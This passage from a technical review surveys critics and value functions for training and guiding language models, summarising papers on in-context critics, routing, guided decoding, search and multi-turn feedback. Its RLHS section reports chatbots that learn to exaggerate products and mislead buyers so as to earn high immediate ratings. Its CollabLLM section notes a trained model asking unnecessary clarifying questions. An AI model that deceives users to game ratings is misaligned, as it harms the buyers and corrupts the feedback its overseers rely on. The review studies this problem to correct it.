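The critic's predictions improved as it saw more rollouts, with diminishing returns. The loss on competition problems was roughly proportional to k^−0.16, where k is the number of rollouts, so doubling k reduced the loss by about 10%. During training, the critic also had a lower loss when it saw other rollouts than when it saw the correct answer instead. The correct answer is enough to check a finished solution, but it doesn't show whether this policy is likely to recover from a particular mistake.

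#### The independence condition

The critic can't use just any information. Given the text so far, the extra information must be independent of the token that the policy chooses next:

I ⊥ aₜ | sₜ

A critic can use extra information I as well as the prefix sₜ. Subtracting its prediction from the reward leaves the average update unchanged if I is independent of the next token aₜ given sₜ. Independent rollouts from the same prompt meet this condition, and so does a fixed reference answer. The rest of the rollout being judged does not, because it contains the next token, and neither does its reward, which may depend on that token.

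A critic given the rollout's own reward can copy it. Then V(s) = R at every token, all the advantages are zero, and the policy learns nothing. Manvi and colleagues trained such a critic, and its training loss fell to zero. On new rollouts, its predictions had zero correlation with those of the in-context critic, compared with 0.57 for a critic with no extra information and 0.70 for one given the correct answer.

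#### Accuracy within a response

The team tested predictions made partway through a response at nine evenly spaced points in each of 16 rollouts, estimating the true value at each point from eight new rollouts. The table shows the average squared error.

| Part of the response | Ordinary critic | In-context critic |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Middle third | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Last third | 0.05 | 0.02 |

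The ordinary critic's error in the middle is worse than it may look, because always predicting 0.5 would give a squared error of at most 0.25. Some of the remaining error of 0.12 comes from the test, since an average of eight rollouts is a noisy estimate. The sample has only 144 points, but the improvement is large in all three parts.

Individual examples suggest that the critic responds to specific steps in the reasoning. In one incorrect solution, the value dropped when the model wrote a wrong formula, well before it gave the final answer. In a correct solution, the value rose after the model withdrew a wrong answer and replaced it.

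#### Training a policy with the critic

The team then used the critic to train the same 1.7-billion-parameter model with PPO. They computed values for 1,024 rollouts, each from a different prompt, and trained the policy on these stored values. GRPO also used 1,024 rollouts.

| Method | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.48% | 45.55% | 72.35% | 80.89% |
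| GRPO | 18.96% | 58.05% | 79.60% | 84.95% |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0.99 | 17.29% | 55.08% | 78.90% | 83.76% |
| PPO, in-context critic, λ = 0.99 | 16.56% | 57.42% | 79.75% | 83.53% |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0 | 11.46% | 47.81% | 71.50% | 80.38% |
| PPO, in-context critic, λ = 0 | 29.27% | 70.31% | 84.65% | 86.85% |

At λ = 0, almost every token's advantage comes entirely from the critic. With the ordinary critic, the policy barely improved on two of the four tests and got slightly worse on the others, while with the in-context critic it outperformed every other method on all four. Its lead over GRPO on AIME 2025 is only about three of 30 problems, but the result is unlikely to be chance because the tests agree.

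It is less clear why the in-context critic made so little difference at λ = 0.99. Manvi and colleagues say that a high λ replaces the detailed signal with the final reward. But for a token 1,000 tokens before the end, λ = 0.99 gives the final reward a weight of only 0.00004, so most advantages in a long response still depend on the critic.

The comparison with GRPO counts only the 1,024 rollouts used to train the policy. The critic had already been trained on a large set of scored rollouts, and each of its predictions also used other rollouts from the same prompt that aren't counted in the 1,024. GRPO also compares rollouts from the same prompt, but only those among its 1,024 training samples. A baseline that fine-tuned the policy on all the correct solutions in the critic's training set reached only 13.02% on AIME, so the extra data alone doesn't explain the gain. The method is most attractive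 when a developer already has many scored rollouts or can reuse the critic.

The experiments covered one small model, mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards, and a single round of training with a fixed critic. In ordinary reinforcement learning the policy keeps changing, so the critic and the rollouts it reads would need regular updates. Memory is another constraint, since 32 rollouts of the maximum 32,000 tokens each would total about a million tokens. Manvi and colleagues leave larger models, other kinds of reward and repeated training to future work.

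### Whether critics are needed

In the interview with Patel in November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said that value functions did not yet play a prominent role in training language models. He expected this to change. If a model spends a thousand steps on an approach and then concludes that it is unpromising, a value function can penalise the decision to try it without waiting for a final answer. Sutskever dismissed the objection that such values are too hard to learn as a "lack of faith in deep learning". But he thought developers could get the same results without value functions, "just more slowly".

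Yue and colleagues claim in *VAPO* that methods with a good critic have a higher performance ceiling. But *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that replacing the critic with group averages matched or exceeded PPO on standard benchmarks while using less memory and computation.

The largest comparison so far mostly supports Sutskever's view. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) ran more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and varied the number of responses per update. A larger batch averages out noise but doesn't remove a critic's bias, so they expected critics to help most when batches were small.

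On mathematics problems, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points with batches of 4 and 16 responses. With batches of 1,024 and 4,096, GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO. On longer tasks where a model ran commands on a computer, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512. The two methods were about equal with batches of 2,048.

Computing time followed the same pattern. On the computer tasks, PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512 in about a quarter of the time (91 GPU-hours versus 342). At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computing time. The computer-task results come from one training run per setting, and the language models had only 3 and 4 billion parameters.

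In the longest version of a simulated running task, GRPO still trailed PPO with λ close to 1 at the largest batch size tested, 65,536. An even larger batch might have closed the gap, but a method that needs that many attempts per update may be impractical. Wei and colleagues also found that GRPO generally needed larger batches to catch up on longer tasks, so the case for a critic is likely to get stronger as developers train models on longer tasks where each attempt takes more computation.

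## Predicting quality before a response is complete

Developers use critics to forecast response quality while training a policy, then discard them. The same kind of forecast is also useful while a model is answering users, because a program can use it to send a prompt to a better-suited model or drop a draft that is going badly.

### Predicting the reward from the prompt

A policy's expected reward on a prompt is the state value V(x). In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026), Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues tested whether a program can estimate this value without generating a response. They used 4,000 prompts, divided equally among general chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding. Five open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each wrote 32 responses to every prompt. A reward model scored the responses, and each model's average score on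 a prompt was the target for prediction.

The predictor uses an off-the-shelf embedding model to turn the prompt into a list of 1,024 numbers, then applies a linear formula to the list to get a predicted reward. The team fitted a separate formula for each language model on half the prompts and tested it on the other half.

This was not guaranteed to work. Bradley–Terry training leaves an unknown offset for each prompt, so the average score on a prompt could in principle be anything. Hasanaliyev and colleagues speculate that reward models end up with a single scale because they are trained on many prompts with only a few responses each, or because refusals get low scores on any prompt.

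The table shows R², the share of the variation in average reward that the predictions account for. A negative value means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average.

| Reward model | R² over all prompts | R² within one category |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 0.46 to 0.59 | 0.19 to 0.50 |
| GRM-2B | 0.29 to 0.45 | −0.21 to 0.61 |
| InternLM | 0.22 to 0.44 | −0.14 to 0.36 |

The ranges cover the five language models. The predictions contain real information, but they are rough, and for some categories they are useless.

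Part of what the formula predicts may also be the offset, which cancels in comparisons between models on the same prompt. Choosing a model for each prompt, known as routing, is therefore a better test. The router picks the model with the highest value of

predicted reward − λ × cost

where cost is proportional to the model's size and λ sets how much the developer cares about it. This gave a better trade-off between reward and cost than sending every prompt to one model. With two of the three reward models, it also beat a rule that knew each prompt's category and used the best model for that category. Adding a model to the pool requires fitting only one new formula, whereas a router trained on comparisons between models needs data for every new pair.

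The expected reward ignores how much a model's responses vary. A model that usually writes poor answers and occasionally a superb one can have a high average and still lose most comparisons. If Δ is the gap between two models' expected rewards and σ limits the spread of each model's rewards, the better model wins with probability of at least

1 − exp(−Δ² / 4σ²)

This is 0.89 when the gap is three times σ, but the bound says little when the gap is small.

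### Predicting success from past results

A formula fitted to one model goes out of date when training changes the model. *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead gives its predictor a record of the model's recent results on 256 prompts, each marked as solved or failed. The predictor uses this record to estimate the probability that the model will solve a new prompt. When the model changes, the developer replaces the record without changing the predictor. V0 can make a prediction before the model has attempted the prompt, whereas Manvi and colleagues' in-context critic needs other responses to the same prompt.

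A frozen embedding model processes each prompt, and a small trained network condenses the result into about 1,000 features. TabPFN, a network pretrained to predict from small tables of data, then compares the new prompt with those in the record. For training data, the team saved about 247 checkpoints of each of three models while training them on mathematics problems with GRPO, and measured success rates with ten rollouts per problem.

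A predictor can reduce its loss on such data by estimating the policy's strength without using the prompt. To prevent this, the team added a Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of prompts from the same policy, one solved and one failed. The policy's strength raises both scores equally and cancels out in their difference, so the predictor can reduce this loss only by distinguishing between the two prompts.

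The table shows the AUROC within each policy. This is the probability that a randomly chosen solved prompt gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Policy | V0, standard test | V0, new prompts only | Ordinary value model, new prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.53 |

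In the standard test, the predictor's training data could have included the same prompts, paired with earlier versions of the policy. The fall in AUROC from about 0.9 to 0.7 suggests that much of its accuracy came from memorizing which prompts are hard. An AUROC of 0.7 is modest but clearly better than the ordinary value model's. In a separate comparison, V0 needed a long record of past results to reach this level. Its AUROC was 0.54 with 32 results, 0.59 with 128, 0.71 with 256 and 0.73 with 512.

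One use is deciding how many rollouts each prompt should get during GRPO training, since a group in which every response succeeds or every response fails teaches the policy nothing. If a prompt gets B rollouts and each succeeds with probability p, Zhang and colleagues value them at

B(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − p)^(B−1)]

This is the expected number of wrong responses, counting groups with no correct response as zero. For eight rollouts, it is 0.5 at p = 0.01, 3.8 at p = 0.1 and 0.8 at p = 0.9, so most of the budget goes to problems that are hard but solvable. The table shows accuracy after training Qwen3-4B.

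| Rollouts per prompt | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 41.0% | 31.9% | 54.5% | 89.3% |
| Based on success in the previous pass through the data | 44.6% | 36.0% | 55.0% | 90.9% |
| Based on V0 | 50.2% | 36.6% | 56.3% | 90.4% |

Unequal allocation helped on all four tests. The evidence that V0 improves on the older success rates is weaker. V0's largest lead, on AIME 2024, was fewer than two of 30 problems, and on MATH-500 it did slightly worse.

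### Why a reward model can misjudge a prefix

An ordinary reward model can score a partial response, but the Bradley–Terry loss used to train it contains only the scores of complete responses. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that the scores of prefixes can therefore take any values without changing the loss. In the extreme case, a reward model gives every prefix a score of zero and every complete response its correct score, so it ranks complete responses perfectly but provides no guidance until the last token.

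Real networks give similar scores to similar texts, so their prefix scores are not random. But a network trained only on complete answers may score a prefix as if it were the whole answer, because its training didn't teach it to score unfinished ones. It could give "Boil it for" a low score because those words are useless as a complete answer to the egg question, even though a good answer could start that way.

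In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an ordinary reward model to guide Qwen3-1.7B token by token on 100 general requests. The average score of its finished responses fell from 1.8 to −9.6. Guidance from two scorers trained on prefixes raised the average to 3.1 and 5.5.

### Reweighting the next token

Guided decoding changes a language model's output without changing its weights. In FUDGE, an early version, Yang and Klein (2021) trained a classifier to predict from a prefix whether the finished text would have some attribute, such as formality, and multiplied each candidate token's probability by the classifier's prediction. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal and colleagues, 2024) used a predicted reward in place of the classifier's prediction. The starting model completes many prefixes, a reward model scores the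 results, and a prefix scorer learns to predict the scores by minimising squared error, so it estimates the state value V under the starting model.

To guide generation, a program multiplies each token's probability by a factor that depends on the value after that token, then rescales the results to sum to 1:

π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) × exp(V(s followed by a) / β)

A smaller β gives stronger guidance. Many papers put β in the numerator, so a larger β gives stronger guidance there. FUDGE's rule is the case where V is the logarithm of the classifier's probability and β is 1.

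In the egg example, the value is 0.35 after "Boil" and 0.9 after "Eight". With β = 0.5, the weights are 0.8 × exp(0.7) = 1.61 and 0.2 × exp(1.8) = 1.21, so the probability of "Eight" rises from 0.20 to 0.43. The optimal policy under a KL penalty with the same β gives "Eight" a probability of 0.41. The results differ because the optimal policy uses V*, the best achievable value under the penalty, which is 0.39 after "Boil" instead of 0.35.

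Rashid and colleagues trained the scorer without any new text. They cut the two responses in each preference pair to the same length and treated the beginning of the chosen response as better than the beginning of the rejected one. Many of these labels are wrong, because a response can start well and go wrong later. With enough data, the difference between two beginnings' scores still estimates how often responses that start one way beat responses that start the other way.

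In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the same group later argued that both methods estimate the wrong quantity. In their example, one prefix leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. Controlled Decoding values them at 0 and 4 and prefers the second, although only the first can reach 6. The group trains its scorer so that a prefix's value equals the highest value among its one-token extensions, and therefore the reward of the best possible completion.

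The better target depends on how the rest of the response is generated. If the starting model finishes it without guidance, 0 and 4 are the correct expectations. If guidance continues and can avoid the bad ending, the first prefix is worth more than its average. The maximum is an upper limit because it is correct only if guidance always succeeds.

The 2025 method's clearest advantage is its speed. Earlier scorers process the text once for every candidate token, so ten candidates take ten passes per step. The new scorer outputs a value for every token in the vocabulary at once. The table shows results for 100 Reddit post summaries generated by a 1-billion-parameter model, with quality measured by a separate reward model.

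| Method | Average reward | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.98 | 2 |
| Reward model trained on complete texts | 1.46 | 32 |
| Controlled Decoding | 1.15 | 29 |
| Scorer trained on shortened preference pairs | 1.56 | 31 |
| Scorer trained on the best completion | 2.05 | 5 |
| Policy trained with DPO, no guidance | 2.08 | 2 |

The standard errors are between 0.15 and 0.19, so the middle three methods are hard to tell apart. The reward model trained on complete texts improved the summaries here, unlike in the experiment by Hu and colleagues. This fits the theory that training on complete texts doesn't determine whether the model's prefix scores are good. On a third dataset, the scorer trained on shortened pairs got a higher average reward than the new one, but took almost five times as long.

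DPO performed as well as the best guided method. Training the DPO policy took about three times as long as training the scorer, but guidance slows down every response. Guidance therefore makes most sense when a developer can't retrain the model or often changes the scoring criteria.

Hu and colleagues reduce the computation by guiding only some of the tokens. Their program computes the entropy of the next-token probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, and calls the scorer only when the entropy is high. In the egg example, it would call the scorer at the first word and at the choice between "a" and "eight", and skip "it for". Guiding between 20% and 80% of tokens gave the best results. Combined with best-of-n, the method reached the same quality with a sixth to a third as many runs of the language model.

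These gains may be partly due to how the team measured quality. The team used one Skywork reward model to produce the training scores and another from the same series to evaluate the results, so the two models probably share some errors. The loss used to train the team's best scorer is also odd because it requires only that the predictions over a response average to the final reward. A scorer could meet this requirement by predicting zero at every token except the last. The loss leaves prefix values as undetermined as ordinary reward training does, so the method's success must depend on how the network generalises.

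### Searching over blocks of text

Guiding each token is impractical for reasoning models, which may write more than 10,000 tokens per answer. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* scores blocks of 4,096 tokens instead. To train its value model, the researchers took solutions by four models of different sizes, cut each solution at four random points, and had a 1.5-billion-parameter model finish it from each point. Unlike step scorers, this method doesn't require a definition of a reasoning step.

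The search starts by generating N blocks. It keeps the half with the highest values, generates two continuations of each, and repeats until the solutions are finished. A vote weighted by each solution's value then determines the answer. The search generates about as much text as writing N separate solutions would, and running the value model adds less than 1% to the computation. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four high-school mathematics competitions from 2024 and 2025, with N = 256.

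| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One solution | 19.4% |
| Majority vote | 39.7% |
| Vote weighted by value | 43.2% |
| Search, then vote weighted by value | 45.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from generating 256 solutions. The value model adds 6 points, of which the search contributes 2.5. Choosing blocks at random instead of by value gave lower accuracy, so the values help during the search. Accuracy also rose, from 40.6% to 42.3%, when a Bradley–Terry model trained only on complete solutions from the same data guided the search. This is another sign that such a model's prefix scores can be useful in practice.

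Using the value model improved on a plain majority vote by 5.9 points for a 7-billion-parameter model but only 1.4 points for a 14-billion-parameter one. On one of the four competitions, the larger model did better with a plain majority vote (67.0% against 59.6%). This may be because the value model was trained on completions from a much smaller model.

The same method works for the document-search agents in *KARL*. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, using a value model to choose each step raised the score from 59.6 to 70.4 with a budget of 17 candidates. A related version of the agent rose from 58.5 to 69.5 by combining 20 independent attempts, so a gain of this size doesn't require a value model.

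*Improving Math Reasoning through Value-guided Informative Search* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses search to produce better training examples. For each problem, the policy writes three ordinary solutions and three with the help of a value model that chooses between passages. GRPO then compares all six. An extra loss trains the policy to imitate passages that the value model rated as improvements. On four mathematics tests, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 40.0%, compared with 36.8% for ordinary GRPO. Both methods ran for the same number of training steps, but the search method took 20 hours instead of 6. Two other search methods took about 40 hours each and did no better than GRPO.

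The value model stayed fixed while the policy improved, and by the end it could barely rank the policy's options. On 35 test problems, the rank correlation between its scores and the options' actual success was 0.15, which is compatible with zero, and its top choice was no better than average. Even so, over training as a whole, solutions written with search were correct about 5 percentage points more often than those written without it.

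Liu and colleagues also show that if every value is within ε of the truth and the search makes K choices, the expected reward can fall below the unguided policy's by up to 2Kε. With ten choices and errors of up to 0.02, it could be as much as 0.4 lower. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) addresses this accumulation of errors by having the program occasionally erase tokens it has already generated, so that one bad early score doesn't commit it to a poor response.

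### The model's own estimate

A language model's internal state may contain information about how good its response will be before the response is complete. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to predict, from a question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. The predictions generalized only partly to new kinds of questions.

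In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for an estimate of expected quality without training the model to produce one. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. At some point the player works out the rule, and from then on satisfies it on the first attempt. They ran these conversations through Qwen3-8B and recorded its hidden states in the first paragraph after the discovery. They averaged the states after the word that satisfied the rule, subtracted the average of the states before it, and averaged this difference across all conversations. They call the resulting direction in the model's internal space the value axis. A text's score is the average cosine similarity between its hidden states and this direction.

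The score separated tokens that came before a rule was met from those that came after, with an AUROC above 0.95 on 25 rules not used to build the axis. The team then tried the score on 455 problems from AIME competitions, asking the model after each solution whether its answer was correct. The score just before the reply separated cases where the model usually answered "yes" from those where it usually answered "no", with an AUROC above 0.75. Solutions in which the model changed course, with words such as "Wait" or "Actually", had lower scores on average, and the score dropped around the change.

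To test whether the direction affects behaviour, the team added it to the hidden states while the model was working. Pushing towards high value made the model predict more often that a partial solution would succeed, and backtrack less. In programming tasks, it wrote shorter code with fewer comments. Pushing towards low value had the opposite effects.

Preference training can shift the estimate. The team used DPO to train 50 copies of the model, each to choose a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a list. The preferred word had the highest score among the options in 21% of trials before training, which is about chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. When the team then told 20 of these models to use their preferred word in the names of functions and variables, they wrote shorter code with fewer comments, as if pushed towards high value.

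These results suggest that the model internally estimates whether its current approach will succeed, but success means whatever the prompt or training has rewarded. In the guessing game, for example, a paragraph with a dash is no better than one without, and "grapefruit" is no better than the other words. No human ratings went into the axis, and the AIME tests compared it with the model's stated confidence, not with the correct answers, so a wrong solution that the model pursues confidently could score highly.

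In the code experiments, the axis separated original programs from copies with one-letter variable names more clearly than from copies with real bugs, although renaming variables doesn't stop a program from working. Among 55,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, the highest scores went to requests to extract a figure in a fixed format, and some of the lowest went to "is Taiwan China?" and a request for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake*. Jiang and colleagues mainly tested one 8-billion-parameter model and note that other ways of building the axis might give a different direction.

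## Scoring a response by what follows it

In a conversation, how useful a response is may depend on the turns that follow it. A response that looks good on its own can lead to a worse result than one that looks incomplete.

Suppose a user asks for a speech for their father's party but doesn't say what the party is for. Half of the users who send this request want a birthday speech and half want a retirement speech. The model can write a birthday speech immediately or ask which one the user wants. The scores below are illustrative, and the final scores include a deduction for the user's wasted time.

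| Response | Score on its own | Final result, birthday | Final result, retirement | Expected final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A birthday speech | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| "Is it for a birthday or a retirement?" | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

If the model writes a birthday speech for a user who wanted a retirement speech, the user can still correct it, but only after reading the wrong draft. Asking first takes every user a little time but leads to the right speech. If the probability of a birthday is p, writing the birthday speech without asking has an expected score of 0.5 + 0.4p, which is higher than the 0.8 for asking only when p is above 0.75.

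In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that ordinary preference data teaches models to guess. Raters who see only one turn can't easily tell whether a question will help, so they may prefer a complete answer that assumes too much. The researchers instead labelled each response by its eventual result. They used ambiguous search questions for which several annotators had given different answers, and treated each answer as what one user wanted. A clarifying question's score was the share of these simulated users who got the answer they wanted after replying to it. If a direct answer and a clarifying question tied, the direct answer was preferred, which discouraged unnecessary questions.

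Training on these labels improved F1 by 4–5% over training on single-turn labels. F1 here measures how well the model's answers match the answers users expected. The models also became about 3% more accurate at deciding when to ask.

### The conversation-level action value

The quantity that these labels estimate is the action value of a whole response:

Q(x, y) = expected R(conversation)

where x is the conversation so far, y is the response, and R scores the finished conversation. The average covers everything the user might write next and everything the policy might write in later turns. Inside a single response, choosing a token determines the next state exactly, but here the next state also depends on the user.

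The value therefore depends on the model's later behaviour as well as the user's, so teaching a model to ask questions is useful only if it also learns to use the answers. If the model ignored the user's answer half the time and wrote a birthday speech anyway, the question in the example would be worth only 0.70, no more than guessing.

### Simulating the rest of the conversation

The most direct estimate comes from continuing the conversation several times and averaging the final scores. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, do this with a second language model that plays the user and has a goal that the assistant can't see. Their score for a finished conversation is

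R = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + judge's score for engagement

where λ sets the penalty for making the user read and write more. To save computation, they simulate only a few turns ahead.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One response immediately supplies code based on assumptions that turn out to be wrong, and another asks about the user's requirements. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code, but the simulated score strongly favored the question, especially when the simulation ran two or three turns ahead.

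The team trained Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. The table compares the original model, the original model prompted to ask questions, and the version trained by repeatedly applying DPO to new responses.

| Task | Original model | Prompted to ask questions | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document writing (word overlap with the target article) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programming (share of code passing tests) | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
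| Mathematics (share correct) | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The average relative gain over the prompted model is about 18%, but the absolute gains are only 2 to 4 points. A judge's rating of interactivity rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 for document writing, which is less surprising because training rewarded engagement directly. On document writing, rewards that accounted for what followed a response also worked better than rewards for the immediate response.

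The trained model asked more questions in general, including some unnecessary ones. On a separate test, it asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, compared with 16% for the original model. But it answered 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write documents with one of the three models. Compared with the original model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4%. People took longest with the prompted model, and one participant complained that it repeated the same questions. Every conversation had to last at least eight turns, which probably gave the trained model more chance to benefit from asking questions than a quick request would.

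### Regressing differences in future reward

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) introduces REFUEL, a method that trains a policy on conversation-level values without averaging many simulations for each response. REFUEL samples two responses, y and y′, at the same point x in a conversation, and simulates the rest of the conversation once from each. If the final rewards are R and R′, R − R′ is a noisy but unbiased estimate of Q(x, y) − Q(x, y′).

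The method then uses the same algebra as DPO, with action values in place of rewards, and trains the policy π to minimise

(β log [π(y | x) / π_old(y | x)] − β log [π(y′ | x) / π_old(y′ | x)] − (R − R′))²

where π_old is the policy that wrote the responses. Squared error is lowest at the average, so the noise in individual conversations cancels out over many examples. If one conversation ends with 0.8 and the other with 0.5, the target is 0.3. With β = 0.5, meeting it would make y about 1.8 times as likely relative to y′ as before.

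REFUEL also addresses a mismatch between training and use. Developers often train a policy only on the last response in a conversation whose earlier turns came from another model. In use, the policy has to continue from its own earlier responses, including its mistakes. REFUEL therefore generates the earlier turns with the current policy.

To test this, the team trained Llama-3-8B in conversations of up to five turns, with Llama-3.1-70B playing the user. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's conversations with the original model's on 500 prompts. REBEL, an earlier method, uses the same kind of regression for single responses.

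| Method | Earlier turns in training | Responses trained | Win rate, turn 1 | Win rate, turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL | From a dataset | Last | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| REBEL | From a dataset | Any turn | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| REBEL | The policy's own | Last | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| REFUEL | The policy's own | Any turn | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no further training | | | 70.4% | 55.4% | 61.2% |

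Both changes seem to improve responses later in the conversation but make the first response somewhat worse. Each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the lead over REBEL trained on its own conversations is uncertain, as is the small model's lead over the 70-billion-parameter one at turn 5.

In a second experiment, the user's questions came from two existing datasets and stayed the same whatever the model wrote. REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons on one dataset and 79.6% on the other, compared with 80.2% and 73.4% for the best alternatives. The questions were real, but this design can't measure the benefit of a clarifying question, because the user never answers it.

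Gao and colleagues also point out a limit to the theory that a DPO policy is implicitly an action-value function. The derivation assumes that each choice fully determines the next state, so it doesn't apply to conversations with an unpredictable user.

### Critics for whole turns

Simulation requires running new conversations to the end for every response it scores. A turn-level critic instead learns to predict the final result, treating each complete response as one action. *Turn-PPO* (2025) replaces PPO's token-level critic with a turn-level one. It also describes an earlier method, ArCHer, which trained a turn-level critic but updated the policy token by token.

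One way to train the critic is to compare its predictions before and after each turn. *From Reasoning to Agentic* gives the update used by a method called AgentPRM:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The term in brackets is again the temporal difference, now taken over a whole turn and the reply to it. α is the learning rate. If the prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.7 over a turn with no immediate reward, then with γ = 1 and α = 0.1 the earlier prediction increases to 0.52.

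*SWEET-RL* (2025) gives a turn-level critic information that the agent doesn't have, much as Venkatraman and colleagues gave theirs the solved Sudoku grid. On tasks where an agent works with a partner on programs and web designs, its success and win rates were 6 percentage points higher than those of the best competing methods. *VETTA* (2026) uses one small network to predict values for both turns and tokens, so it can credit a turn as a whole and still distinguish between the tokens in it. On four benchmarks, its overall success rates were higher than those of other methods, both with and without critics. On two of them, a critic built from only the first layers of the language model still performed well and ran much faster.

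### Judging in hindsight

Human raters can also take consequences into account, but they normally have to guess them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this guesswork lets a model raise its score without helping the user. For example, if a shop's chatbot exaggerates what a television can do, the buyer expects to be happy with the television and rates the conversation highly.

The paper defines the foresight value as the usefulness that a rater expects, given beliefs that the chatbot may have influenced. It defines the hindsight value as the usefulness expected under a separate model of the world that doesn't take the chatbot's claims as input. In hindsight feedback, a simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, and a world model then simulates the outcome. The rater judges the conversation only after this simulation.

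Liang and colleagues tested this with artificial shops. The chatbot knows the features of three products, and the customer has one requirement, such as 8K resolution. True utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product doesn't meet the requirement. Otherwise it is the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. If two suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one gives a utility of 1 and buying the other gives about 0.77.

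A language model played the customers and raters during training. When it rated conversations immediately, Llama-2-7B trained with PPO reached a satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility fell to −0.71. When the rater first learned whether the purchase met the requirement, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but true utility was higher, at 0.18.

The team then tested two DPO-trained versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement.

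| Feedback in training | Immediate rating | Rating in hindsight | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have seen little difference between a chatbot that misled people and one that mostly didn't. The shopping tasks were artificial, with assigned requirements and pre-written chatbot answers, but the differences in outcome were large.

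Hindsight helps only with the consequences the rater sees. In one failure, the chatbot recommended a $950 dishwasher and didn't mention a suitable one for $770. The simulated outcome showed that the purchase met the requirement, but not that the customer had overpaid.

### Predicting what an action leads to

Agents that act in an environment have a similar problem, because the final reward shows whether the task succeeded but not what would have happened after a different action. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe WM-PPO, a method that predicts the immediate result of several actions and then uses a critic to value each predicted result.

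At each step, the policy proposes four actions and carries out the first. A world model trained on the agent's past experience predicts the text the environment would return after each distinct action, and PPO's critic estimates the probability of eventual success from each predicted state. Scoring actions this way distinguishes how much an action matters from how much it changes. For example, opening a cupboard may reveal a long list of irrelevant objects, while heating a mug may complete an essential step but produce only a short confirmation.

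The team first tested the idea without changing the policy. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, choosing the most common of the four proposals succeeded in 56.9% of games. Choosing the proposal whose predicted result had the highest value from the critic succeeded in 66.4%. Replacing the predicted results with real ones, obtained by trying each action in a copy of the environment, raised this to 70.4%.

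Training uses these values to make the policy more likely to choose the action with the best predicted result. Their average over the four proposals also serves as an extra target for the critic. Only the policy remains after training.

The critic's comparisons are often unreliable. In the preliminary test, it ordered just 57% of action pairs correctly, although this rose to 71% in the quarter with the largest gaps between values. WM-PPO therefore checks the comparisons against real outcomes. It returns to earlier points in some games, takes a different action and plays to the end. It then groups the comparisons by the size of the gap and gives each group a weight:

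weight = n/(n + 40) × g/0.05, limited to between 0 and 1

Here n is the number of real comparisons in the group, and g is how much more often the preferred action succeeded than the other. With 160 comparisons and g = 0.04, the weight is 0.64. Groups with fewer than 20 comparisons get no weight.

The table shows success rates for a 4-billion-parameter policy, averaged over three training runs. ScienceWorld is a harder set of simulated science tasks.

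| Method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
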